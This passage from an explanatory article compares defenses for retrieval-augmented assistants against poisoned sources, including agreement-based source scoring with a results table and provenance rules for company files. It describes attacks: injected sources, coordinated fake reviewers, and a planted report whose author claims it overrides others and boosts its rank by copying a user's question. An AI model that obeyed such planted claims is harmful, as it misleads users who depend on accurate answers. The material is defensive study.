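Suppose 60% of the claims are true, and two careful sources judge them all correctly. Their verdicts on the same claim always match, while their verdicts on two different claims match 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. The program subtracts the second rate from the first, so the score is 1 − 0.52 = 0.48. Two sources that contradict every claim also always match on the same claim, but they score zero because they always match on different claims too.

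Each question in the experiments had seven sources, which a Gemini model wrote from a reference answer. Four were faithful paraphrases, one was correct but had little detail, one contained a plausible falsehood and one contained a prompt injection. The table shows how often the summary gave the right answer. ClashEval is a set of questions on subjects such as news, names and drugs.

| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
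|---|---|---|
| One summary of all sources | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Keeping only claims that most sources support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Scoring sources by agreement | 72.3% | 77.1% |

In another test, Jiang and colleagues added four sources that contradicted every claim. Simple majority scoring ranked these four highly and placed the source with the injection above the truthful ones. The new method scored those four near zero and kept the others in the right order.

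These conditions favoured the method because the four faithful sources paraphrased the same text, so they agreed with one another more than independent authors would. Each question cost about $0.07 at commercial prices, and the researchers suggest running the method on only a sample of questions to build a record of which sources are reliable.

The proof that honesty is rewarded assumes that a summary yields many independent claims, that the other sources are informative on average, and that different sources make their mistakes independently. Fake reviewers who repeat the same story would violate the last assumption, and their agreement on particular claims could look like honest corroboration. The test with four added sources doesn't cover this case because those sources rejected everything. A genuine buyer whose headphones have a rare fault could also lose points for reporting it, since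 the report may contradict everyone else's.

### When the truth is in a single file

All these methods depend on several accurate documents covering the same point. Product reviews often meet that condition, but a company's files may not. In the Copilot example, only two reports covered the quarter. Alice's gave the true sales figures and Eve's gave false ones, so a vote between them would end in a tie.

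More elaborate rules do no better. In RobustRAG, only two passages would produce an answer, so the method would keep the keywords from both. ReliabilityRAG would keep whichever report ranked higher, and Eve could improve her rank by guessing Bob's question and copying it into her report. TrustRAG would draw on the model's existing information about jacket sales, but the model has none. In the method of Jiang's group, the two reports would contradict each other about sales, and the score would not favor Alice's.

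Most of the documents can also be wrong even without an attack. A company may have three drafts with a preliminary revenue figure and one set of audited accounts with the final figure. A system that picked the most common figure would report the preliminary one.

To settle questions like these, the company needs to decide in advance whose figures take precedence on each subject. The program then applies that rule using provenance records. For regional sales, the regional manager's report might take precedence over anything from the sales staff.

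Isolation is still useful here, even though voting isn't. A separate model call could read each report and return only the quarter, the region and the revenue. The program would then look up the authors and select Alice's figures. Eve's claim that her report overrides all others would have no effect, because the output has no field for it and the call that reads Alice's report doesn't include Eve's text. The program would need a separate rule for genuine corrections, such as letting a newer report replace an older one only if it comes from the same author or someone with more authority.

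The program could also note that another document, which it would identify by author, gives different figures. Bob would then see roughly what Copilot showed him when Eve tried a plain forgery, and he could ask her about it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a company can presumably trace a planted internal document to the employee responsible, which is much harder with an anonymous reviewer.

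Such rules can't help if the person with authority lies. They also don't cover meeting notes, half-finished plans or old emails, which have no official version. For those, the assistant can show the conflicting statements with their authors and dates, and the reader has to decide which to believe.
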